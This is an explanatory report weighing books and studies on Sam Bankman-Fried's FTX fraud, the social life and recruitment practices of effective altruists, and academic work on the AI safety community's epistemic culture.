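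Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017, and in 2019 he started FTX, where customers could trade and store cryptocurrency. Alameda secretly used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money to repay its lenders and to pay for investments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX didn't have it, and both companies went bankrupt. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he was subsequently sentenced to 25 years in prison. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. In June 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (Grinstein, 2026) reported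 that he had asked the Justice Department for clemency. The appeals court upheld his conviction later that week.

### Trust among believers

Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball* and *The Big Short*, met Bankman-Fried as a favour to a friend. According to Air Mail's *Going Infinite*, the friend was a financier who was considering a deal with FTX in late 2021 and asked Lewis to find out who Bankman-Fried was. Lewis and Bankman-Fried went for a hike near Lewis's home in Berkeley, and Lewis was charmed. He began following Bankman-Fried in the spring of 2022 and kept seeing him after the collapse. His book, also titled *Going Infinite* (2023), came out on the day the trial began.

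In Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried heard William MacAskill speak to a small group of students in 2012. MacAskill told them they would work about 80,000 hours in their lives and should judge those hours by how many lives they saved. He said a student who was good at maths might save the most lives by earning a lot and giving it away. Bankman-Fried became a trader at Jane Street Capital, a Wall Street firm, and then left to trade cryptocurrency.

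Bankman-Fried's first investors and employees were all effective altruists, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism*. Anyone with access to Alameda's accounts could have sent its cryptocurrency to a private account and vanished, so he needed people he could trust completely. Lewis writes that no Wall Street firm could have produced that much trust. By early 2018 Alameda had about twenty effective altruists, most of them in their twenties, and only one had traded in financial markets before.

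Shared belief is a sensible safeguard against employees stealing for themselves, because someone who plans to give everything to the same charities as the boss has little reason to run off with the money. But it does not protect against carelessness, or against someone who would take other people's money for the cause. Banks guard against both with auditors, separate accounts and managers who can say no, and Alameda had few of these.

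Bankman-Fried wanted to let a program called Modelbot trade automatically with about $170 million, most of it lent by Jaan Tallinn, an effective altruist who had made his fortune at Skype. His colleagues, who were also effective altruists, feared it could lose everything within an hour. One of the managers, Tara Mac Aulay, told Lewis that she agreed to let it run only while Bankman-Fried and someone else watched it. She said he switched it on as soon as she went home, and then fell asleep.

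About $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ripple also went missing. Bankman-Fried thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it would turn up, and saw no harm in counting 80 per cent of it as still there. His colleagues rightly answered that if it never came back, investors would say Alameda had lied to them. The expected value of $3.2 million was useful for deciding how hard to look for the tokens, but investors who asked what the firm owned needed to know that the tokens were missing.

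In April 2018 the entire management team and half the employees walked out. Nishad Singh, an engineer who stayed, told Lewis that they had argued about how far the movement should have Bankman-Fried "excommunicated" for deceiving effective altruists and wasting their talent. The people who used that word were trying to remove a leader they thought dishonest, so it isn't proof of a cult, even if it sounds like it. They failed because he owned the whole company. They left with severance pay, so nobody was forcing them to stay, and their shared beliefs hadn't stopped them from seeing his faults.

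The people who stayed, including Singh, concluded instead that Bankman-Fried had been right all along, after Modelbot made money at once and the Ripple turned up at an exchange that hadn't known whose it was. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of those who left had warned MacAskill and other leading effective altruists about him. The warnings evidently didn't reach many people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Jane Street, writes in *Book Review: Going Infinite* (2023) that he heard no such complaints until FTX was falling apart.

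### Work, home and money in the Bahamas

FTX moved to the Bahamas in 2021. Ricki Heicklen, another former Jane Street trader, describes life there in *Michael Lewis's Blind Side*, published in Asterisk. Employees were far from home and had no social life outside work, and a person's boss was often also a friend, housemate or lover. Bankman-Fried disliked job titles and organisation charts, which made it hard to know who was responsible for what, or who earned more. FTX had no chief financial officer. Bankman-Fried told Lewis that the main requirement for FTX's directors was a willingness to sign documents electronically at three in the morning, and he couldn't remember the names of the other two directors.

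The staff shared a psychiatrist, George Lerner, who was already treating about twenty effective altruists before he followed them to the Bahamas. He had no medical licence there and worked as a "senior professional coach". He told Lewis that these patients saw their feelings as an obstacle to reducing decisions to numbers. By April 2022, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had an on-and-off relationship with Bankman-Fried, was miserable in her job and wanted to leave. But she wrote that running the firm might have a far higher expected value than anything else she could do, so she shouldn't consider quitting until she had spent a long time working out the value of the alternatives. This method of choosing between careers gave her a reason to stay, because she never found the time to compare them.

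Bankman-Fried had more direct power over his employees' money. FTX paid some of them partly in Serum, a cryptocurrency it had created. When Serum's price soared, he thought the staff were becoming too rich to work fourteen-hour days, so he used a clause in the contract to stop them from selling it for seven years. Many also kept their savings on the exchange. Constance Wang, a senior executive, lost about $25 million and was left with $80,000 in an ordinary bank account. Her loss suggests that she didn't know about the fraud, since she would otherwise have moved the money.

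In January 2022 Heicklen decided to leave Jane Street for a new cryptocurrency firm that Bankman-Fried was funding. The move alarmed a family friend who knew about financial fraud, so Heicklen sent her new employers a few dozen questions. Within hours they told her not to come in the next day. They said she lacked the skills for the job, which she accepts was true, but they also worried that she wanted more formal plans than they did. She infers that FTX filtered out cautious people before they could see its accounts. One firm's treatment of one recruit can't establish this, but the 2018 walkout also removed cautious people, on a larger scale.

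She doesn't claim to have been immune. A few months later she needed a job, bought a ticket to Nassau, and within two weeks had an excellent position at a non-profit that FTX's foundation funded. Her story helps explain why so few people asked questions. Those who got close to Bankman-Fried hoped for a salary or a grant, and many sincerely thought the grant would do a lot of good.

### Did Bankman-Fried fool Lewis?

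Many reviewers also thought Lewis had got too close to his subject. Roberts (2023) wrote in Fortune's *'Going Infinite' review* that Lewis "got played by his own protagonist". Molly White, a prominent critic of cryptocurrency, called the book an "admiring biography" in *Michael Lewis's Going Infinite*. The New York Times' *Even Michael Lewis Can't Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) described Lewis as unusually flummoxed by his material, since his books normally give readers an unsung hero to root for.

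Mowshowitz loved the book but thought Lewis had missed its point. In his view, Lewis gathered all the evidence a reader needs to see that Bankman-Fried lied constantly, but didn't see it himself. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone paid Lewis, and thinks Lewis can't resist a brilliant outsider who believes everyone else is an idiot.

Heicklen's more precise complaint is that Bankman-Fried disarmed people by speaking in probabilities and that Lewis never checked the numbers. Her best example is a bet from Bankman-Fried's time as an intern at Jane Street, where no intern could lose more than $100 a day to the others. He made a bet with a fellow intern that would pay him more the further the day's largest loss rose above $65. He then paid other interns $1 each to flip a coin with him for almost $100. The first flip produced a loss close to the maximum, so he had nearly all the profit he could make,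 but he flipped three more times. Lewis tells the story as one about a man who put expected value above other people's feelings, but by Heicklen's arithmetic each extra flip cost Bankman-Fried $1 on average and served only to humiliate his rival.

Lewis defended the book on *60 Minutes* as a kind of letter to the jury, saying that the lawyers would tell two stories and his was better than either. He also said that FTX wasn't a Ponzi scheme and had a great real business. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review offers a better defence, that reporting how Bankman-Fried saw things isn't the same as agreeing with him. That is fair for most of the book. Hostile reviewers took much of their evidence from the book, and a writer who had kept his distance could hardly have obtained Ellison's private letters or Singh's account of the walkout.

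The defence fails on the question of the missing money. Lewis compared what had come into the two companies with what had gone out, found billions unaccounted for, and eventually concluded that much of it was still there. The bankruptcy lawyers later recovered enough to repay customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022. But a shop assistant who takes $1,000 from the till and bets it on a horse has stolen it even if the horse wins. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the appeals court took the same view, and that Bankman-Fried's claim that he could have repaid everyone made no difference.

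*How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection, that Lewis treats most of his characters like zoo animals and presents effective altruists as clever children who trust neither emotions nor adults. Lewis also repeats Singh's remark that Alameda's early investors, who charged 50 per cent interest, were loan sharks. Heicklen notes that hedge fund investors commonly keep about 80 per cent of the profits. She admits the comparison is imperfect, because a borrower owes interest even after a loss, but Lewis gives his readers no comparison. So if Lewis was won over, it was by Bankman-Fried and the friends who stayed loyal to him, and the book is less favourable to the people who had left. *Going Infinite quick review*, also on the Forum, sensibly recommends the book as one account among several.

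### A sceptic and a philosopher of fraud

Zeke Faux, an investigative reporter at Bloomberg, began *Number Go Up* (2023) as a sceptic about the whole crypto industry. He first investigated Tether, a company that issues digital coins supposedly backed by real dollars, to find out whether the dollars existed. In Retrospect's review of *Going Infinite* compares the two books and describes Faux's as "almost autobiographical", since he tells the story through his own travels. He visited Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas early in 2022, and returned after FTX collapsed to question him for hours in his penthouse. Bankman-Fried blamed bad accounting for the missing billions, much as he did when he talked to Lewis.

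Faux gives effective altruism a modest part, as the reason Bankman-Fried gave for wanting the money. He is more interested in an industry where people could raise billions on the strength of a story, which makes his book a useful corrective to accounts that begin with philosophy. Do Kwon of Terraform Labs and Alex Mashinsky of the lender Celsius also went to prison for huge cryptocurrency frauds, and neither had any connection with effective altruism. Faux's scepticism didn't lead him to discover the fraud either, and he published a largely friendly profile of Bankman-Fried in April 2022.

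Morris, a financial journalist who covered cryptocurrency for years, focuses mainly on ideas in *Stealing the Future* (2025), subtitled *Sam Bankman-Fried, Elite Fraud, and the Cult of Techno-Utopia*. He calls the book "forensic philosophy" rather than journalism. He argues that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried rationalise his crimes and left him with the blind spots that ruined him. In the book's description on Barnes & Noble, the publisher makes the same charge against longtermism and transhumanism, and says the same ideas are central to OpenAI. The "cult" in the subtitle therefore refers to an outlook shared by much of the technology elite, not to the household in Nassau, although a charge of cultish control there would have had some factual basis.

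An endorsement on Repeater Books' *Stealing the Future* goes further and credits Morris with showing that Bankman-Fried was the "logical outcome" of effective altruist ethics and Silicon Valley's incentives. That claim is too strong, because thousands of people accepted those ethics without stealing anything, including the managers who walked out of Alameda. Bankman-Fried had also absorbed much of his moral outlook at home. His parents, both Stanford professors, called themselves utilitarians, and his mother published an article called "Beyond Blame" in 2013, according to Prospect's review of Lewis. Mowshowitz thinks Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian and that MacAskill gave him a number to maximise.

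The movement's practical help is easier to demonstrate. Effective altruists gave Alameda its first capital and staff, and their good opinion of Bankman-Fried made him look trustworthy to outsiders. This help would have been just as useful to him if he hadn't believed the philosophy.

*Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026), a review of Morris's book, opens with a February 2026 post from Bankman-Fried's account praising Donald Trump for welcoming cryptocurrency companies back to America. Bankman-Fried had been one of the Democrats' biggest donors. The post suggests that he will say whatever is useful, but he is in prison and wants a pardon, so it isn't a fair test of his convictions.

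### The bet that always looks worth taking

One explanation of the fraud is that Bankman-Fried sincerely tried to maximise the good he did and accepted enormous risks for it. Silver also saw him as a gambler. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would, and that he would keep playing double or nothing.

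Suppose a donor has $1 billion and can stake all of it on a coin flip with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it. The expected value of the flip is 0.51 × $2 billion, or $1.02 billion, so a donor who cares only about expected value should flip. If the donor wins, the same calculation applies to the $2 billion, and then to the $4 billion.

After ten flips the expected value is $1 billion times 1.02 to the tenth power, or about $1.22 billion. But the donor has money left only after winning every flip, and the chance of that is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. A donor who wins all ten has just over $1 trillion. Each further flip raises the expected value, so a donor who follows the rule never stops flipping and is certain to lose everything eventually.

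Most people avoid this because they are risk-averse, meaning that they value each extra dollar less as they get richer. A standard way to represent this is to value money by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. A gambler who values money this way would stake only 2 per cent of his wealth on this coin, which is the difference between his chances of winning and losing, so he could never lose everything on a single flip.

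Bankman-Fried argued for ignoring risk on the grounds that the millionth life saved matters as much as the first, so an altruist shouldn't value extra money less just because he already has a lot of it. This is roughly right for small donors. If a thousand of them each take a separate gamble at good odds, some will lose, but together they will probably have more to give. It was a poor argument for Bankman-Fried, who supplied a large part of his movement's money, because the charities that relied on him would all suffer together if he lost. Mowshowitz adds that Bankman-Fried had no idea how to spend even the money he already had efficiently. Most of the money he risked also belonged to customers who had never agreed to the bet.

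### What the witnesses said

Ellison's testimony is the best support for the gambling explanation. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that view. He had also told her he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. At sentencing, Kaplan mentioned the coin and said that Bankman-Fried regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to please the prosecutors, but her evidence agreed with what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public.

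Mowshowitz finds further evidence of sincerity in Alameda's early accounts. In 2018 the firm gave $1.5 million to effective altruist causes, even though it was short of cash and borrowing at 50 per cent interest. A fraudster who only wanted to look generous could have done so for far less money.

Other testimony is consistent with ordinary fraud disguised by moral claims. Ellison said she drew up seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX. Gary Wang, who wrote most of FTX's code, testified that Alameda could withdraw money it didn't have, and that FTX used a random number to calculate the insurance fund size it published. The appeals court said Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank".

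This evidence makes it very hard to believe Bankman-Fried's story of an accounting muddle, which intrigued Lewis. It helps less in deciding whether Bankman-Fried was a sincere utilitarian or a cynic. A cynic would hide the theft to stay rich, but a utilitarian who saw nothing wrong with lying would also hide it, to protect the money he meant to give away. His spending doesn't settle the question either, since it included both a penthouse worth more than $30 million and large gifts to pandemic prevention.

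Someone close to Bankman-Fried might have stopped him, and the testimony about his friends helps explain why nobody did. Adam Yedidia, a friend from university, worked for FTX and lived in the penthouse. He testified that in the summer of 2022, after learning that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion, he asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried replied that they had been bulletproof the year before but weren't any more. Yedidia kept working because he trusted Bankman-Fried and Ellison to deal with it, whereas an auditor would have asked to see the accounts.

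The closed social circle is the best supported of the three explanations, partly because it doesn't depend on knowing what Bankman-Fried was thinking. It also fits the 2018 walkout, which removed the people most likely to object. But friendship and shared housing can protect a fraud in any business, so this explanation counts against how these people lived more than what they believed. Members of the circle also showed little loyalty once the money was gone. Ellison, Wang and Singh, who had all lived with Bankman-Fried, pleaded guilty and testified against him.

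Rationalists and effective altruists still disagree about their share of the blame. In the comments under Mowshowitz's review, one reader argued that the movement had examined itself far more than a political party would after a similar scandal, and that members would now speak up "like antibodies" if another Bankman-Fried appeared. Another asked what changes would prevent a repeat, and wasn't satisfied with the answer. Commenters also said that MacAskill had written up his reflections, but that the board of the charity housing several effective altruist organisations asked him not to publish them because of the legal and public-relations risk. He did discuss FTX at length on podcasts in 2024. One commenter recalled talking to many people about Bankman-Fried's "shady things" before the collapse, and said that many of them had approved. He didn't think they would have endorsed stealing deposits,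 but guessed that a good number would have accepted using customers' money temporarily if it had ended well.

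## Fieldwork among effective altruists

Journalists wrote books about the effective altruists at FTX because of the crime there. A few researchers, most of them students, have studied ordinary members, who gave to charity, went to talks and worried about whether they were doing enough. A student usually has a few months and a handful of willing contacts, so a dissertation can show how some members think and feel, but not how many others share those views and feelings.

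### A member asks for an ethnography

In *I want an ethnography of EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruist Holly Elmore (2019) called for an outsider to study the movement. She argued that members' biggest disagreements came from values and starting assumptions, such as how real a catastrophe felt to them, which debate couldn't settle. She also argued that as longtermism spread, members were making fewer predictions that events could soon prove wrong. She wanted someone to set aside whether members' beliefs were true and describe what those beliefs did for the group. Above all, she wanted to know which beliefs had "the greatest reason to persist without being true".

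A commenter who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central organisation, would have preferred members to write down their own reasons for giving. Elmore answered that an ethnographer could notice things members were too embedded to see. Another commenter recalled that Giles Fraser, a priest, had compared the London group to "an evangelical youth group", without meaning it unkindly. A more sceptical commenter asked whether anyone, especially the movement's prominent figures, would really want an observer to expose their blind spots.

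A group with a closed doctrine would be unlikely to ask which of its beliefs survive for social reasons. But approving of a study in principle is easy, and Elmore's post didn't by itself lead anyone to do fieldwork. It did draw attention to two earlier studies, Nick Philips's 2015 thesis "Rational Faith" and Dan Artus's dissertation on the London group.

### Data and guilt in London

Artus (2018) interviewed effective altruists and went to their events for his unpublished dissertation, *Radical consequence and heretical knots*. Neither the abstract nor the passages that members quoted on the Forum give the dissertation's academic level, the length of the fieldwork or the number of participants, so his findings are best treated as a few well-observed cases.

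Members found his dissertation hard to read. *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots* (Griffes, 2019) linked to it, and one reader finished the first chapter, got little out of it and asked for a summary. He had got stuck on a passage in which "the creation of the self spills over into the negotiated co-creation of worlds". Others quoted parts they liked, including a description of the happiness researcher Michael Plant, a visiting speaker, as a mixture of Thor and a Californian surfer. Elmore had hoped an outsider would help members examine their own thinking, but this one had written for anthropologists.

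Artus's central idea is that effective altruists, in trying to do the most good, tie together data, feeling and their sense of who they are. He calls this the "Heretical Knot". Many outsiders find it offensive because of the kind of person they would have to become, though they can't point to any single practice that offends them. David Nash, who had brought the dissertation to other members' attention, explained the knot by writing that people could always do more good, so they keep second-guessing themselves and burn out trying. One of Artus's participants described giving to a local charity as a guilty pleasure, an "empathic hit" comparable to buying an ice cream.

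Crowley had conceded that effective altruism deserved a fraction of a point for leaders who control members through guilt. In Artus's account, members feel this guilt without a leader's prompting, because anyone who accepts the argument can work out that they haven't given enough. The guilt is therefore poor evidence of coercion, though it would make members easier to exploit if a leader tried.

Artus also writes that data had enough "moral authority" for his participants to determine the course of a life. A member he calls Claire relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she could. Following data differs from obeying a leader because anyone can check the data and the analysts can revise it, but in practice few people check. The CEA employee who replied to Elmore guessed that more than 90 per cent of the members of Giving What We Can had no method of their own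 for choosing where to donate. Patients trust doctors in much the same way, but this trust gives the evaluators great influence over what the movement does, particularly if they come to favour a different cause.

Claire said she tried to minimise the role of emotion in her ethical decisions, but she also told Artus that members commonly used emotion to motivate themselves, for instance by watching films of factory farms. Artus thinks effective altruists work out what would help most and feel empathy afterwards, and he rejects the accusation that they don't see the people they help. By comparison, Lewis's portrayal of effective altruists as trusting no emotions at all looks like a caricature.

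Artus's most useful case for judging the cult charge is a volunteer he calls Sarah. She had complained of elitism, but she objected less to anything the members did than to the future self they seemed to be offering her. She wanted to do good without becoming that person, so she thanked the members for their time and left. His account mentions no attempt to stop her.

A reader in Griffes's thread recognised the pattern. She thought some people leave without faulting the logic, because they can't see themselves as the hero of a story about "earning to give", the path MacAskill had recommended to Bankman-Fried. Sarah's case shows that a person could hear the arguments, reject the identity and leave. But a volunteer like Sarah has far less to lose than someone who works for the movement and lives with its members, and only survey data on people who leave could show how typical Sarah was.

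### How people become effective altruists

Joanna Wiaterek wrote "Being an EA", an undergraduate dissertation in social anthropology, between August 2022 and May 2023. She studied effective altruists in more than one country, but her summary doesn't give the number of participants. She says she worked from a few specific examples and draws no conclusions about the whole movement. She was a sympathetic observer who hoped the personal stories would inspire other effective altruists. FTX collapsed while she was working on the dissertation, and she recorded some members' doubts about whether they still wanted to identify with the movement.

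She argues that effective altruism is a lifestyle movement, a term sociologists use for people who pursue social change mainly through everyday choices, as vegans do, rather than through protests or political parties. This helps explain how a cause can shape someone's diet, career and friendships without anyone giving orders. Critics of the community often infer control from such total belonging, and her argument weakens that inference.

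Wiaterek also compares members' altruism to sharing, extended across space and time. Anthropologists often distinguish sharing from giving gifts. A gift tends to create a debt, if only of gratitude, whereas people who share food in a camp may accept that the others have a claim to it. On this reading, an effective altruist treats a stranger in Malawi, or someone not yet born, as one of the people in the camp. This is an attractive account of donors who expect no thanks, but it fits less well where the movement's money goes to its own members.

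Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, found a great deal of such spending. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) lists grants for therapy, personal assistants, housing and retreats. Her most striking case is a 17-year-old who, within about a year, had gained work experience at the Future of Humanity Institute, an internship, a university scholarship and a $50,000 fellowship. The teenager then received a grant to leave school early and study for A-levels in Trajan House, the Oxford building Becker visited. These opportunities might appeal to many families, and nothing suggests that anyone forced the teenager to accept them. Still, someone who owes their schooling, income and first jobs to one movement before turning 18 would find it much harder to leave than Sarah did.

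Sarah Paust, a doctoral student in anthropology at the University of California, Los Angeles, is studying how people become effective altruists. Her project draws on research into religious conversion, a term anthropologists don't use to mean brainwashing. They study how a person gradually takes on a group's vocabulary, habits and friends, and comes to retell their own life in its terms, and many doubt that conversion usually happens in a single moment. A medical student, for example, might begin by saying that doctors save lives, and a year later say that a doctor makes little difference because someone else would have treated the same patients. An anthropologist can trace that change without deciding whether the student was right.

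UCLA's description of Paust's project mentions the United States and the Netherlands. Paust asks how "rational compassion" alters wider ideas of the good. The description contains a plan but no findings, so it isn't evidence for or against the cult charge. It calls the movement's vision "techno-utopian", which suggests Paust began from a critical position.

Effective altruists also use the word "convert", and more bluntly. Gleiberman quotes Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers Chivers met, who wrote in 2020 that younger people might be easier to convert because they "have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". A parent could reasonably find that alarming, though it is also unusually frank for a recruiter to post this publicly.

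### Malaria nets in public, AI at the core

Posts like this one are Gleiberman's main evidence. She observed the movement online for four years, gathered more than 12,000 texts and based her paper on 4,836 of them, about a quarter of which came from three forums. She did not open forum accounts or interview members, because she expected them to be more candid with one another than with her. She calls her approach ethnographic, but it is more like archival work than like Artus's interviews. Her paper went through peer review. It and a companion working paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), subtitled "Doing transhumanism better", are chapters of a larger study.

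She had some reason to expect guarded answers. CEA advises members to consult it before they speak to journalists or researchers. She asked CEA to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. CEA asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying. She found the price, £14,854,000, in the public land registry.

Gleiberman argues that effective altruism has been two projects under one name since it began. The public one is to persuade people to give to proven charities for the world's poor. The other, which she calls "core EA", is to prevent human extinction, above all by making AI safe, and it grew out of the transhumanist circles that Gebru and Torres also describe. She thinks the movement connects the two by using words that people approve of without asking exactly what they mean. Newcomers, for example, take "impartiality" to mean that a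 child in another country matters as much as a child next door. Committed members also take it to mean that someone born a million years from now matters as much as someone alive today. The meaning of "evidence" changes in a similar way, from randomised trials of malaria nets to expected values based on a forecaster's own guesses.

CEA described its recruitment as a funnel, a term from marketing. People who have merely heard of the movement are at the top. Some become followers and then participants, who may take the giving pledge, and a few reach the "core" and choose their careers accordingly. Gleiberman says poverty drew people in at the top, while AI became more important further down.

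Several of her documents support this. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, discussing the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with a high-school student, said it was right to talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (the risk of extinction). Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet" about the subject in public. Brennan, who wanted everyone to be honest about their preferred cause, complained in 2017 that some introductory articles used examples about poverty even though the people who wrote them donated only to MIRI.

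### Did the movement hide its priorities?

Some of the people Gleiberman quotes thought malaria nets were far less important than AI, but recommended talking about nets anyway. This goes beyond the ordinary practice of opening with whatever an audience will find easiest to understand, since an animal charity that puts a puppy on its leaflets still wants people to care about puppies. A newcomer who had read only the public material could reasonably feel misled. Jan Kulveit, who runs summer schools for gifted teenagers, joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the leading members cared most about the far future. But he was uneasy about the gap between their views and the public material, and said that, with some exaggeration, it resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

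But the movement's leaders discussed all this on open websites, so "concealment" is too strong a word for the movement as a whole. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new members often started with poverty or animals and then found the arguments about extinction convincing. Peter Singer's popular 2015 book on effective altruism discussed Bostrom and MIRI in its final chapter, although Singer told readers not to mind if such discussions led in strange directions. By 2019 a guide for local groups was warning organisers that newcomers who heard only about poverty might later feel they had fallen for a "bait and switch". Gleiberman also quotes a member who took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped".

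Quotations can also mislead when a critic chooses them to characterise thousands of people. In *EA Has A Lying Problem*, the blogger Constantin used forum comments to accuse the movement of undervaluing honesty. In a follow-up, *Response to Criticism* (2017), she described her method as quoting some members, interpreting the attitude behind their words and claiming that it was pervasive. She also said that the replies had impressed her, because people answered her arguments directly and changed their minds. Gleiberman's paper uses much the same method, and it doesn't count how many of the 4,836 texts fit Gleiberman's account.

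Her interpretations sometimes go further than the quotations support. She says that Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted to keep funding other causes only to protect the movement's public image. But in the passage she quotes, he says his "primary reason" is that abandoning them would break "implicit promises" to the outside world, so he may have cared about more than reputation.

Gleiberman's argument that interest in AI wasn't new is well supported. Toby Ord was already working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. The philosopher Alice Crary, a hostile critic, seems to have moved towards this view. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) called longtermism an outgrowth of a movement that had first focused on poverty and farm animals. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining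 Democracy*, Crary (2026) says longtermism came first, and that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented" but grew out of discussions about AGI and related subjects.

Early interest in extinction risk does not show that effective altruists had already decided to put it first. The pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of its general membership was heavily interested in extinction risk, though the most committed members were. If that was right, then for at least 85 per cent of members the focus on poverty was not a cover for concern about extinction. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI a priority only in 2016, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later wrote that his views were "very far from where I expected to end up". Gleiberman presents this remark as a way of easing newcomers towards a strange doctrine, but it may simply be true.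 *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on many interviews and treats the choice between poverty and AI as a continuing dispute within the movement.

The documents are therefore evidence that where the money went and what most members cared about changed, and that some leaders knew the outreach strategy gave a false impression. They don't establish that the founders faked an interest in poverty to recruit people to AI safety.

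Gleiberman's harshest claim is that people who move down the funnel are "being indoctrinated into a belief system". She relies partly on the movement's 2017 survey, according to which newcomers tended to favour work on poverty and then branched out into other causes. Persuasion could produce that pattern, but so could people leaving. Suppose that 100 people join, 80 who favour work on poverty and 20 who favour work on AI. If 60 of the first group leave and nobody changes their mind, the share who favour AI rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Gleiberman notes that many people who resisted the new emphasis seem to have drifted away.

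Other members did change their minds, and the forums contain hints of social pressure. One member wrote in 2020 that the smart people they trusted all seemed to be longtermists, and described feeling "a vague obligation to join in too". Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, had written that people who worked on the far future were generally cleverer and better informed than those who worked on poverty. A newcomer who wanted to look clever would have had a reason to favour the far future. Michael Plant, the speaker who had so impressed Artus, complained in 2022 that members could hold any view they liked "so long as it's longtermism", though he was able to say so on the movement's own forum. Gleiberman interviewed none of these people, so she couldn't ask whether an argument had persuaded them or they had merely wanted to belong.

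Recruits now have less reason to feel tricked because they know what they are joining, though they are also joining younger. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the latest cohort of student effective altruists is concerned almost exclusively with AI and extinction. Many of them attended related summer camps in high school.

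## Academic studies of how the AI safety community makes knowledge

Two academic studies examine how the AI safety community, which has its own forums, forecasts, research papers and prizes, comes to treat certain claims about AI as knowledge and how it spreads them. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies at Berkeley, published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" with four colleagues from her time at Princeton. In 2025 Taillandier and colleagues made AI safety one of three case studies in their article on effective altruism. The findings bear on whether the community's doctrine is closed to evidence, though neither team set out to decide whether the community is a cult.

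### Epistemic culture

An epistemic culture is the set of habits, equipment and relationships through which people in a field come to know what they know. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina set out the concept in a 1999 book comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge collaborations and spent much of their time studying their own detector's errors. The biologists worked at separate benches and, when an experiment failed, tended to vary the procedure and try again. Both did good science but had different ideas of what made a result convincing. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, ask how fields with different cultures manage to work together (the "alignment" in their title has nothing to do with AI). Every field has an epistemic culture, so saying that AI safety researchers have one is not a criticism.

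Ahmed's team go further and argue, according to Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Its members build the community and produce knowledge at the same time, and each activity strengthens the other. The team trace this at four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

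The 2024 paper is an ethnography only in a loose sense, because its sites are four kinds of activity rather than places where the researchers lived or worked. All four leave a public record. Ahmed says in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, and looked early on at 80,000 Hours and its job listings. She had mixed with members of the community for years at Berkeley, and she has also interviewed people about what they do when they work on alignment, but Princeton CITP lists those interviews as a separate project. The paper is therefore better evidence of what the community publishes, funds and rewards than of how its members treat one another in private.

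Ahmed's paper appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), which also included the TESCREAL paper. The issue's editors say in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that they wanted to publish work about power that was hard to publish elsewhere. Earlier reviewers had complained that such papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. For this issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work. Fellow critics are gentler reviewers than anonymous strangers, so the paper's generalisations deserve particular care.

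### How the four sites recruit and confirm

80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and neglectedness. A student who accepts that AI scores highly on all three can look for work on a job board, where the listings have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Each student who takes such a job makes the career look more normal to other students. Ahmed points out that AI safety is no longer neglected, which ought to weaken the case for each new recruit. Career advisers could fairly reply that AI has become more important as it has become more capable. But if a rise in one score always makes up for a fall in another, the ranking can never show that AI safety has become a lower priority.

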